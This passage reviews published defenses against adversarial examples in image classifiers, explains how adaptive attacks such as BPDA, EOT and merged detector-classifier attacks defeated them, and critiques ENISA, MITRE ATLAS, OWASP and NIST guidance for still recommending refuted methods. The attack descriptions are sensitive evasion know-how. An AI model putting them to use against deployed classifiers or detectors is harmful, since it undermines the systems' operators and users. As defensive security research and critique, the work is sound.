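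Some of the papers had combined their method with adversarial training and reported higher robustness than either gave alone. For thermometer encoding, BPDA cut the combination's accuracy from 80% to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept roughly 50%. The designers had trained the network against their own attack, which was too weak to make it much more robust. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not improve its robustness.

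### JPEG compression

Input transformations are attractive because a developer can put them in front of an existing model, often without retraining it. The simplest is JPEG compression. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, which discards much of the fine detail. Developers hope this also removes the adversarial change.

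Early evidence for JPEG compression as a defense was mixed. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often undid small changes made by the fast gradient sign method but not larger ones. It concluded that compression alone could not protect a model. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) presented compression as a defense after testing it on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, using the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Changes that small are easy to erase, so success against DeepFool is weak evidence for the defense.

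*Shield* (2018) compresses each block of an image at a quality level picked at random from four. It also trains the classifier on compressed images and combines several models. This is harder to attack than ordinary compression, but an attacker can use BPDA to approximate the gradient through the rounding and EOT to average over the random quality levels.

In an adaptive attack, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass ordinary JPEG compression, treating the compression as if it left the image unchanged. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that Shin and Song had also made adversarial examples that still work after compression. The survey adds that, even without an adaptive attack, strong compression makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, while weak compression often leaves the adversarial change intact.

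### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used transformations to detect attacks. One of their squeezers reduces the number of color levels, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system classifies the original image and each squeezed version, then adds up the absolute differences between each squeezed version's class probabilities and the original's. The total runs from 0, when the predictions agree, to 2, when the model is certain of a different class for each of the two images. If the largest total exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image.

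Suppose the model gives "stop sign" 95% and "speed limit" 5% on the original image, then 90% and 10% on the squeezed copy. The score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of about 1.14, so the image passes. If squeezing instead changes the probabilities to 10% and 90%, the score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, and the system rejects the image.

Across eleven existing attacks, the best detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They wrongly rejected between 4% and 8% of ordinary images. But on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of the examples from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because the method makes larger changes, while their squeezers were good at removing small ones.

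He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built adaptive attacks on the squeezers. The median filter was easy to attack because they could include it in the model and compute gradients through it. For color reduction, they checked after each attack step whether the color-reduced image also fooled the network, and they restarted from many random points. Both attacks succeeded on every image in the main settings. The table shows the average total length of the change needed to fool the network.

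| Squeezer | Dataset | Without squeezer | With squeezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color reduced to 1 bit | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Color reduced to 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |

Smoothing gave no protection. Color reduction forced the attacker to make changes three to four times larger, but He and colleagues judged the altered CIFAR-10 images indistinguishable from the originals. The full detector, which combines both squeezers, was not much stronger than color reduction alone.

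Xu and colleagues responded with their own tests on MNIST. Their newer detector had a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the 0.3076 in the version He and colleagues had attacked, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68%. They also objected that many of the successful images were visibly distorted. When they clipped every pixel change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

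The objection about distorted images is fair, but the 1% doesn't show that the detector is robust. The attack minimized the total length of the change, and clipping its results to the pixel limit afterward is a poor substitute for an attack that respects that limit from the start. Xu and colleagues also made one squeezer random, which cut the attack success rate from 68% to 17%. An attack on three versions of that squeezer at once raised it to 46.5%, though with even larger changes.

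*Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* limited its main claim to attackers who don't know about the defense, and said that adaptive attacks needed more study. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) challenges even that limited claim. It reports that existing attacks at stronger settings could get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

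### Rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling, color reduction and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the picture. Total variation minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest image that fits them, by minimizing

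mismatch with the kept pixels + 0.03 × total variation

where total variation measures the differences between neighboring pixels. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches, all taken from clean images. In theory the result contains no pixels that the attacker has touched.

Guo and colleagues reported that their best defense stopped 60% of strong "gray-box" attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Their gray-box attacker knows the network's design and parameters but doesn't know that the defense exists. They had set out to find defenses that would still work against an attacker who knew about them, but they left testing against one to future work. They called JPEG compression and color reduction weak even under the easier conditions they did test.

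Guo and colleagues had more faith in total variation minimization and quilting because both are random and hard to differentiate. They considered it a weakness of adversarial training that an attacker can compute gradients through the trained network. This is backward, because researchers need working gradients to find out whether a network is robust. The mistake also affected their comparison with an adversarially trained model. Under DeepFool, that model classified 1.84% of images correctly, while a combination of their transformations classified 51.51% correctly. But the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained model and only part of the transformation defense, a difference they acknowledged.

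Athalye and colleagues attacked all five. They used EOT on the random crops, BPDA on color reduction and JPEG compression, and both on the two methods that rebuild the image. The strongest defense had kept more than 60% accuracy against the smallest changes that Guo and colleagues considered. The new attack reduced this to 0% with changes of the same size, and always made the network give the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Athalye and colleagues noted that the defense might be stronger against someone who doesn't know the exact quilting process.

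### Random resizing and padding

The defense in Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, needs no retraining and almost no extra computation. It enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide, which gives 12,528 possible results. An adversarial change that depends on exact pixel positions may stop working after the image is resized and shifted.

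The defense worked very well against attackers who didn't know about the resizing. DeepFool cut an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to 0% on images the network had originally classified correctly, and the defense restored accuracy to 98.3%. Combined with adversarial training, the method came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defense competition, while adversarial training without it came 56th.

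Xie and colleagues considered informed attackers. They optimized the adversarial change against one fixed pattern of resizing and padding, and then against a fixed set of patterns. Accuracy under the strongest of these attacks was still 32.8%. They wrote that an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once would be stronger but was "computationally impossible".

An attacker can succeed without using every pattern. The attack with a fixed set failed because the adversarial change fit those patterns too closely. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) draws new patterns at each step, so the change has to work on patterns in general. With each pixel value changed by at most about 8/255, the usual limit, EOT cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network in all ten random trials.

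### Detectors

Adversarial examples had proved so hard to classify correctly that several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows its design and training method but not its parameters, and one who knows all its parameters.

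Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported even against the first attacker, who used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could get imperceptible adversarial examples past all of them.

Several of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell adversarial images from natural ones. One of them caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. To fool it and the classifier together, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial":

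score for an ordinary class = the classifier's logit for that class

score for "adversarial" = (the detector's logit + 1) × the classifier's highest logit

The detector's logit is positive when it classifies an image as adversarial. If the classifier's highest logit is 8 and the detector's is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and becomes the merged model's output. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the extra class scores only 4, so the merged model outputs the classifier's top class. An image that the merged model assigns to an ordinary wrong class has therefore evaded the detector as well as the classifier. An existing attack on this merged model succeeded every time, with changes averaging 2.31 in total length, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

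A similar detector also failed when its parameters were secret. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy on different data, created adversarial examples against the copy and tested them on the original. The examples succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than the same procedure needed against an undefended network.

Another detector depended on a quirk of MNIST. It checked images for unusual activity in directions in which natural images hardly vary, and adversarial digits showed a lot of it. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image border, where the pixels of natural digits are almost always exactly zero but existing attacks had changed them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the signal disappeared on that dataset.

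The most successful detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and rejected images on which the outputs varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. They looked for the cause rather than assuming the detector was robust, and found that its score was badly suited to their optimization. They instead averaged the loss over several fixed choices of units, much as EOT does, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than usual, though they remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

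A designer who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defense resists adaptive attacks. Something similar happened with local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the nine ICLR methods, which measures how an image sits among its neighbors inside the network. Its inventors didn't intend it as a defense, but they tried to evade it with an adaptive attack and failed completely. Athalye and colleagues then ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier labeled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as natural, about the same rate as for unaltered images.

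Checking published detectors was also slow. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten methods, even after asking the designers, so they had to rebuild those methods before they could attack them.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

These refutations changed how researchers test defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share of new defenses whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. It also examines whether the newer defenses were better as a result.

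They chose thirteen defenses, each accepted at one of the three leading machine learning conferences. Every defense had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where they expected two to fail for the same reason, they picked only one. They reported every defense they selected, so the results don't cover only the easiest targets, but the thirteen are not a random sample.

All thirteen were weaker than claimed. Before submitting the paper, the researchers contacted the designers of every defense and offered them code or adversarial examples so they could check the results. One team did not reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked.

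The next table gives some of the results for CIFAR-10. The limit was about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | Idea | Under earlier attacks | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Networks trained to disagree about wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Networks that each learn a different yes-or-no task | 57% | Under 5% |
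| Max-Mahalanobis loss | A different loss during training | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends each input with random other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, as a detector | One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, as a classifier | The same detectors, used to choose the class | 55% | 37% |

Some defended networks kept some accuracy under attack, but that accuracy often came from something other than the defense. Mixup inference blends images, which added almost nothing to a network that had already been through a form of adversarial training and scored 42.5% without the defense. The last classifier in the table was less robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training.

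Existing attack techniques were enough to break the ensemble diversity defense. Its designers had tested it using standard attacks with only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from different starting points lowered accuracy to 7%, and adding a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

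The paper proposing error-correcting codes had shown one of the 2018 warning signs. It reported nearly 40% accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray, so no classifier could do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. The designers had nevertheless cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. A chain of unnecessary exponentials and logarithms was masking the gradients by making them unstable, and removing it restored them. The Max-Mahalanobis loss also produced extreme logits, much like those of defensive distillation, but dividing them by a constant was not enough to break the defense.

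One detector relied on the observation that adversarial examples are more sensitive to random noise than natural images. Its paper claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The new attack matched the logits of a natural image from another class, averaging over the noise, and the detector caught none of the resulting images. The sensitivity to noise came from the particular attacks the designers had tried, as the nonzero border pixels had on MNIST.

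The researchers needed no new techniques. Most of their attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used a loss function that matched the attacker's goal. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. They did not conclude that the ideas behind the thirteen defenses were worthless. One idea, training a network on images with random pixels missing, seemed to make the network slightly more robust even without the rest of the defense.

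*MeanSparse*, a 2024 paper, has a milder form of the same problem. Its filter passed the designers' own adaptive test, but the measured benefit disappeared under stronger attacks.

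## What standards and official guides recommend

By the end of 2020, researchers had publicly broken defensive distillation, the common input transformations and most published detectors. All four guides below were published or revised after that. Three still recommend at least one of these defenses, and they vary in how much information they include about its failure.

### ENISA's catalogue of controls

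*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a catalogue of 37 security controls. ENISA compiled it from more than 200 documents and reviewed it with a working group of experts. Sixteen controls are specific to machine learning, and the rest are ordinary measures such as managing access rights. The main table defines each control, and Annex C suggests techniques for implementing it, with numbered references to a 232-item bibliography.

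One of ENISA's controls is to choose a more resilient model design. Its example is defensive distillation, which it says "may allow deep neural networks to better deal with evasion attacks". ENISA lists the method again in Annex C as one of six techniques against evasion, and points out in the conclusion that it applies only to neural networks. It does not warn in any of these passages that Carlini and Wagner had broken the method five years earlier.

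ENISA's own bibliography includes the refutation, Carlini and Wagner's second paper, whose three attacks succeeded on every image. The bibliography lists that paper twice, as items 33 and 100, and also lists the paper that proposed defensive distillation twice, as items 110 and 213. In Annex C, ENISA cites both entries for the defense paper in support of its recommendation, but does not cite the attack paper beside them. It cites the attack paper in another annex, as evidence that evasion attacks are a threat. The paper is good evidence of that, but it is also a thorough test of defensive distillation, and someone reading the row on resilient design would not learn about that test.

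ENISA also recommends adding a "detector subnetwork", a small network trained to spot adversarial examples, and cites a 2017 paper that proposed one. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors had tested that method. ENISA's bibliography lists the study under a title that begins "Defense still has a long way", but Annex C doesn't cite it in the row on detection. Annex C cites it in the rows on resilient model design and differential privacy, a technique for protecting the people whose data went into a model. The study has nothing to do with differential privacy, so a numbering error may explain that citation.

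Annex C also lists "Gradient Masking", without explanation, under a control that ENISA defines as limiting what the model reveals to users, for example by returning the predicted class without its probability. Hiding the probabilities does not change the model's gradients, so it is different from gradient masking. The annex cites a general review of attacks and defenses and a 2015 study of attacks that use confidence scores to recover private data.

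ENISA's bibliography includes a 2017 talk, "Gradient masking in machine learning", by Nicolas Papernot, one of the inventors of defensive distillation. ENISA cites it for two other controls, which are adversarial training and choosing models that are less vulnerable to adversarial examples made for a different model. The bibliography doesn't list the paper by Athalye and colleagues on obfuscated gradients.

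ENISA writes that an input transformation, such as adding random noise, can make a model more robust and harder for an attacker to understand. The only caveat is a footnote advising that the changes shouldn't harm performance on ordinary inputs too much. One of the four sources is Xie and colleagues' paper on random resizing and padding. Athalye and colleagues had reduced that defense's accuracy to 0.0% three years before the catalogue came out.

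Even adversarial training, the defense that works, appears in a weakened form. ENISA tells developers to add "some adversarial examples to the training dataset" during data collection, cleaning and preprocessing. Proper adversarial training makes new examples at every training step, because a fixed batch made in advance doesn't adapt as the network changes. The catalogue does allow for continuous training in some applications, and its Annex C cites papers that describe the full method.

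ENISA acknowledges in its executive summary that nobody had validated the controls in depth. In the conclusion, it warns that there is "no silver bullet" and that adaptive attackers may get past some controls. It also calls for standard benchmarks so that organizations use the methods that perform best. These warnings are accurate, but they cover all the controls at once, so a reader can't tell from them that adversarial training had survived years of adaptive attacks and defensive distillation had not.

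In its entries on hiding information about the model, the agency warned that research had shown attackers often need very little information, but it gave no similarly specific warning about defensive distillation.

### MITRE ATLAS

The ATLAS countermeasure entry on hardening models, AML.M0003, dates from April 2023. In 2024 it suggested "adversarial training or network distillation". "Network distillation" could have meant ordinary distillation for compressing models, defensive distillation, or the robust distillation that Goldblum and colleagues developed.

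The July 2026 edition of the entry, which MITRE last changed on July 31, is clearer. It now lists four techniques: adversarial training, robust model architectures, defensive distillation and certified robustness methods. Adding certified methods is an improvement, but the new text also specifies that "distillation" means defensive distillation, the version that doesn't work.

The entry lists all four as techniques that robustness "may include", without ranking them or describing how much compute they need. Defensive distillation offers almost no protection, but it needs much less compute than adversarial training or certified methods, so a team that chose on compute alone might well pick it.

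The entry has no references, so a reader can't follow a citation to find out what happened to the method. The other MITRE entries on adversarial examples have none either, although some newer entries, including the one on guardrails for language models, list sources.

MITRE handled input transformations better. In entry AML.M0010, it suggests denoising, compression, reconstruction, resampling, feature squeezing and randomized transformations. Researchers have broken examples of most of these, but MITRE also tells readers to evaluate such methods "against adaptive adversaries that account for the preprocessing operation". A team that followed this instruction competently would discover the weaknesses itself. The instruction doesn't include the results of the tests that others have already run.

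The advice to test against an attacker who knows about the defense is missing from AML.M0015, MITRE's entry on detecting adversarial inputs. The entry recommends statistical tests, auxiliary models and consistency checks, among other methods. The ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested included statistical tests and auxiliary networks, and feature squeezing, as originally used, is a consistency check. MITRE names feature squeezing only in its entry on transformations, but a developer who wants to use it as a detector would look in AML.M0015 and not find that advice.

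The entry on ensembles, AML.M0006, has the same gap. MITRE recommends combining several models that differ in design, training or input features, so that an adversarial example that fools one model doesn't decide the outcome. This is sensible in principle, but an attacker who knows about the ensemble can attack all its members together, and the ensemble diversity defense failed completely under better attacks. That result doesn't show that every ensemble fails, but it is a good reason to ask for an adaptive test.

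Another entry, AML.M0017, depends partly on secrecy. It advises developers to consider computing a model's input features in the cloud, so that attackers don't have access to the preprocessing. This may slow some attackers down, but it is a poor substitute for a defense that still works when the attacker knows its design.

MITRE is more careful about conventional controls. Its entry on limiting queries, for instance, notes that limits may not stop attacks that need few queries or run against an offline copy of the model.

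### The OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, runs the AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security that contributors keep revising. In May 2024, the guide's advice on evasion attacks was in *Threats through use*. By May 2026, the longer *Input threats* had replaced it. Some of the advice improved over those two years, and some got worse.

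OWASP's 2024 entry on input distortion is the best account of a broken defense in any of the three guides that recommend one. OWASP suggests adding noise, smoothing or JPEG compression. It then explains that such defenses often rely on gradient masking, and that attackers can get past non-differentiable steps with BPDA and past randomness with EOT. It adds that shattered gradients don't affect black-box attacks, because those attacks don't use gradients. The references include the papers that proposed feature squeezing, JPEG compression and random resizing, along with papers that broke those defenses.

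OWASP is more hopeful in that entry about random transformations, a group of defenses that apply a random selection of changes to each input. It states that they are random enough to make EOT computationally inefficient. Xie and colleagues had made a similar argument about random resizing and padding, which EOT then defeated. Random transformations vary much more than that, so the earlier failure doesn't show that EOT would defeat them too. But even if an attack takes a lot of computation today, the adversarial examples may still exist.

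The 2024 entry on distillation also cites the refutation but confuses two methods. Its title, "Adversarial-robust distillation", is close to the name of Goldblum and colleagues' method. Its text describes defensive distillation as making the model less sensitive to small changes, a claim that Carlini and Wagner's experiments contradicted.

OWASP then advises care because "security concerns have arisen" about the method's effectiveness, which is a very mild way to describe a refutation. But unlike ENISA and MITRE, OWASP cites Carlini and Wagner's first paper, right after the original proposal, so a reader who checks the references will learn that the defense failed.

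In May 2026, OWASP still listed distillation as one of five controls specifically for evasion. The overview describes distillation in one line as an attempt to smooth decision boundaries.

#### Gradient masking as a recommendation

The advice on gradient masking is the most confused. In both years, OWASP lists it as a way to address robustness problems. It describes masking as a technique for making training more efficient and defending models against attack, and names adversarial training as one way to achieve it. This is mostly backward, since adversarial training masks gradients only when it goes wrong.

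The description does mention drawbacks, including the computation required and "potential in effectiveness against all types of attacks", a typing error, presumably for "ineffectiveness". The error was there in 2024 and was still there two years later. Both versions cite the paper by Athalye and colleagues that explains why masked gradients provide a false sense of security.

Other parts of the entry changed, mostly for the worse. In 2024 OWASP ended the advice with a warning that security concerns had arisen about robust model designs in general. By 2026 OWASP had removed that warning and added an explanation of how to mask gradients. It says regularization may "flatten" them, and quantization or thresholding may "break" their smoothness. Breaking their smoothness produces shattered gradients, which an attacker can usually get around with BPDA.

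The 2026 entry also names k-winners-take-all (misspelled as "kTWA"), gated batch normalization and ensembles as commonly used methods. OWASP cautions that they are "still prone to attacks by highly determined threat actors". For k-winners-take-all, this understates the problem, because researchers had already published an attack that breaks it, and using a published attack doesn't take unusual determination.

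The entry also suggests, without citing an experiment, that combining gradient masking with ensembles may improve robustness. A 2017 paper by He et al. found little benefit in a related idea, combining two weak squeezers. OWASP had cited that paper in 2024, in the entry on input distortion.

Elsewhere on the 2026 page, OWASP warns that hiding confidence scores can resemble gradient masking, "which is known to be a fragile defense if used alone". The same page therefore describes gradient masking both as fragile and as a way to make a model robust. The qualification "if used alone" might reconcile the two descriptions, but the page offers no evidence that gradient masking becomes reliable when combined with something else.

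#### Detectors and rate limits

OWASP warned in 2024 that attackers could design inputs to fool both the detector and the main model. The 2026 version keeps that warning and adds that detection works less well on its own when attackers adapt quickly. It also advises regular evaluation and combining detection with other defenses. ENISA and MITRE each say less about detectors.

The reference lists are less helpful. Both years' lists include "The odds are odd" and cite "Early methods for detecting adversarial images" twice. Both papers proposed detectors that later studies broke. The 2026 list adds local intrinsic dimensionality, which Athalye and colleagues had also broken.

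Neither list includes Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors or the study of thirteen defenses. Both include Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper "Detecting adversarial examples is (nearly) as hard as classifying them". Its title alone should make a careful reader suspicious of the other entries, but it doesn't identify which detectors have failed.

OWASP is much more concrete about rate limits. It estimates that an evasion attack takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model, and typically about a tenth as many if they know everything about it. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week, which gives defenders time to notice it. OWASP also notes that attackers can open several accounts, and that a transfer attack needs no queries to the target because the attacker can prepare it on a similar model.

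A security team can use those numbers to work out whether a rate limit is worth having. None of the three guides includes comparable numbers for distillation or gradient masking where these are recommended, such as how accurate a defended model remained under an adaptive attack, though those figures have been public for years.

OWASP may add to the confusion by listing Papernot and McDaniel's *Extending Defensive Distillation* under adversarial training. The 2017 paper tries to repair defensive distillation, which involves no adversarial training. Without an explanation, a reader may take the title as a sign that defensive distillation is still being developed successfully.

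### NIST's taxonomy

The NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, with editions dated 2023 and 2025, discusses the failures of evasion defenses before giving recommendations. It states that many proposed mitigations proved ineffective against stronger attacks, and it cites three large evaluations: Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors, Athalye and colleagues' work on obfuscated gradients, and the 2020 study of thirteen defenses. It also repeats the main lesson of the 2020 study, that designers should build adaptive attacks against a new defense instead of relying on well-known ones.

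They only then name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly within certain limits. They note that all three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy and require additional computation.

The comparison is a little unfair to the other guides. NIST set out to classify attacks and mitigations and agree on terms, while ENISA and MITRE were listing things for organizations to do. Such lists have less room for the history of each technique, but space doesn't explain the difference here, because NIST's three approaches take up no more room than the four in ATLAS. If MITRE removed "defensive distillation", its list would be close to NIST's.

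By 2023, guide writers could find out which defenses had been refuted without reading dozens of conference papers. NIST, a US government agency, had summarized the results in a few paragraphs of its free report. MITRE still added defensive distillation to ATLAS after that.

### Formal standards

Formal standards may come to matter more than any of these guides. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. A company that follows a harmonized European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18282, on AI cybersecurity, to serve as such a standard. ISO/IEC 27090 is a related international project on security threats to AI systems. Standards bodies usually sell their documents instead of posting them online, so outsiders can't easily check whether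 either text recommends a broken defense.

Older standards gave developers little specific guidance. In May 2026 OWASP still marked the detection of adversarial inputs as "not covered yet" in ISO/IEC standards, and noted that ISO/IEC TR 24029, a technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, doesn't explicitly discuss them. Developers who wanted named techniques had to look in guides such as ENISA's, and OWASP points readers to the two rows of Annex C that contain defensive distillation and gradient masking.

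### The guides compared

The table covers only the warnings and citations that appear in the same entry as the defense, unless it notes otherwise.

| Document | Date | Defense named | Caveat given | Refutation cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | December 2021 | Defensive distillation | None; general warning in the conclusion | No; cited elsewhere as evidence of the threat |
| ENISA | December 2021 | Gradient masking | None specific to it | No |
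| ENISA | December 2021 | Input modification | Avoid too much harm to ordinary performance | No |
| ENISA | December 2021 | Detector subnetworks | None | No; cited for other controls |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2024 | "Network distillation" | None | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | Defensive distillation | None | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | Input transformations, including feature squeezing | Test against adaptive attackers | No |
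| MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | Detectors | None | No |
| OWASP | May 2024 | Defensive distillation | "Security concerns have arisen" | Yes |
| OWASP | May 2024 | Gradient masking | Cost, limited effectiveness, general concerns about robust designs | Yes |
| OWASP | May 2024 | Input distortion | Often relies on gradient masking; BPDA and EOT can defeat it | Yes |
| OWASP | May 2024 | Detectors | Attackers may fool the detector and the model together | Only a general paper on the difficulty of detection |
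| OWASP | May 2026 | Gradient masking | Cost and limited effectiveness; "fragile" in another entry | Yes |
| OWASP | May 2026 | Detectors | Attackers may fool both; evaluate regularly and combine with other controls | Only a general paper on the difficulty of detection |
| NIST | 2023 and 2025 | Recommends adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification | Many other mitigations failed; these three have costs | Yes, three large evaluations |

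## How recommendations are copied into vendor pages, toolkits and courses

Other organizations link to the advice in these guides, copy it into databases and product documentation, and base exams on it. In doing so, they can drop warnings and sometimes state the advice more confidently. One chain runs from ENISA's catalogue through the OWASP AI Exchange to draft standards and a professional exam. Another runs from MITRE ATLAS to a security company's advice to its customers.

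### From research papers to ENISA's list

When Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, they acknowledged that they had tried only one attack. ENISA's Annex C introduces the method with "the literature provides the following technique", which is accurate but shows only that someone has proposed it. ENISA introduces adversarial training in almost the same words, so readers can't tell from the annex which of the two had survived testing.

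Part of ENISA's list probably came from surveys, not from the original papers. ENISA cites a 2019 survey by Tong Chen and colleagues, *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, for five of its controls. Annex C lists five kinds of adversarial training, including "gradient band" training, an obscure method for path-finding agents that Chen and several co-authors had proposed a year before the survey.

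ENISA's annex cites another survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2020), by Han Xu and colleagues, among its sources for gradient masking. That survey treats defensive distillation as a form of gradient masking and warns that such methods are not safe. ENISA included the name of the technique but left out the warning.

ENISA tells organizations to check regularly for new attacks and defenses, but its entry on defensive distillation was already five years out of date when it published the catalogue.

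### OWASP's links to ENISA

OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* links each of its five specific controls for evasion to one or two rows in Annex C. The table shows these links as of August 2026.

| OWASP control | Row in ENISA's Annex C | Techniques in that row | Warning in OWASP's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion input handling | Tools to detect adversarial examples | Detector subnetworks | Attackers may fool the detector and the model together |
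| Evasion-robust model | More resilient model design | Defensive distillation and five others | Determined attackers can still succeed |
| Evasion-robust model | Reduce the information given by the model | Gradient masking | Costly, with limited effectiveness |
| Adversarial training | Add some adversarial examples to the training data | Five kinds of adversarial training | Costly; may not work against new attacks |
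| Input distortion | Apply modifications on inputs | Randomization, transformation and denoising | Attackers have ways around it |
| Adversarial-robust distillation | More resilient model design | Defensive distillation and five others | "Security concerns have arisen" |

None of the ENISA rows contains a warning. The omission is clearest in the entry on distillation, where OWASP cites Carlini and Wagner's refutation, then sends the reader to an ENISA row that recommends the method without comment. A careful reader might take that row as a reason to worry less about the refutation.

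OWASP AI Exchange adds to the problem by presenting these links as standards. Its heading above them was "Links to standards" in 2024 and "Useful standards include" by 2026. ENISA's catalogue is a list of techniques from the literature, not a standard. But for most of these controls, OWASP notes that ISO/IEC standards don't cover the subject yet, so ENISA's row is the only item under the heading and in effect serves as the standard.

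The links also suggest where OWASP's odd advice on gradient masking came from. ENISA filed gradient masking under reducing the information a model gives its users, where it doesn't belong. That row most closely matches OWASP's control on hiding confidence scores, but OWASP links it to the control on robust model design, which is also where OWASP recommends gradient masking. The simplest explanation is that OWASP's contributors found the technique in ENISA's row and moved it to a control where it made more sense, although they could have found it elsewhere and added the link later.

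#### A warning that disappeared during editing

OWASP itself removed one of its best warnings. In 2024, OWASP explained in its entry on input distortion that these defenses often rely on gradient masking, and it named BPDA and EOT as the attacks that get around them. By August 2026, OWASP AI Exchange had replaced that explanation with a single sentence: "However, there are ways in which attackers can work around this." The entry's advice now also begins with the statement that input distortion defenses "are effective against both evasion attacks and data poisoning attacks".

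The entry still describes black-box attacks as "not affected by shattered gradients", but the edit removed the sentence that introduced shattered gradients. The eight references are the same as in 2024 and include the papers that broke several of these defenses, so readers can still find the warning there, though they now have much less reason to look.

OWASP also strengthened a claim about random transformations with a small change in wording. In 2024, it wrote that the transformations make it inefficient to compute adversarial examples using EOT, which is one attack. In 2026, it wrote that they make it "computationally difficult for attackers to create adversarial examples", which covers all attacks.

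OWASP's editors have added warnings too. In the 2026 entry on anomalous input, they explain that looking for unusual inputs is often ineffective against evasion because attackers design adversarial examples to look normal. The 2024 version mentioned only that some adversarial inputs could bypass detection.

### From OWASP to standards

OWASP's text may also reach formal standards. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reports that the project contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. The *AI Exchange* homepage calls the guide "THE source on AI security" and credits it with shaping both documents.

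OWASP gives the number of pages but doesn't identify them, so these claims don't show that either draft recommends defensive distillation or gradient masking. The 70 pages might cover other subjects, and the standards committees may have removed weak advice. But the advice could gain legal weight under the AI Act through this contribution.

Overlap in the people and research behind these documents also makes agreement between them less informative. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, works on ISO/IEC 27090 and is a co-editor in the European standards effort. OWASP's roadmap includes bringing research done for the European standard back into the AI Exchange and mapping the guide to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and other frameworks. This coordination helps readers who want consistent advice, but if all of these documents eventually recommend the same technique, they won't be independent confirmations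 of it.

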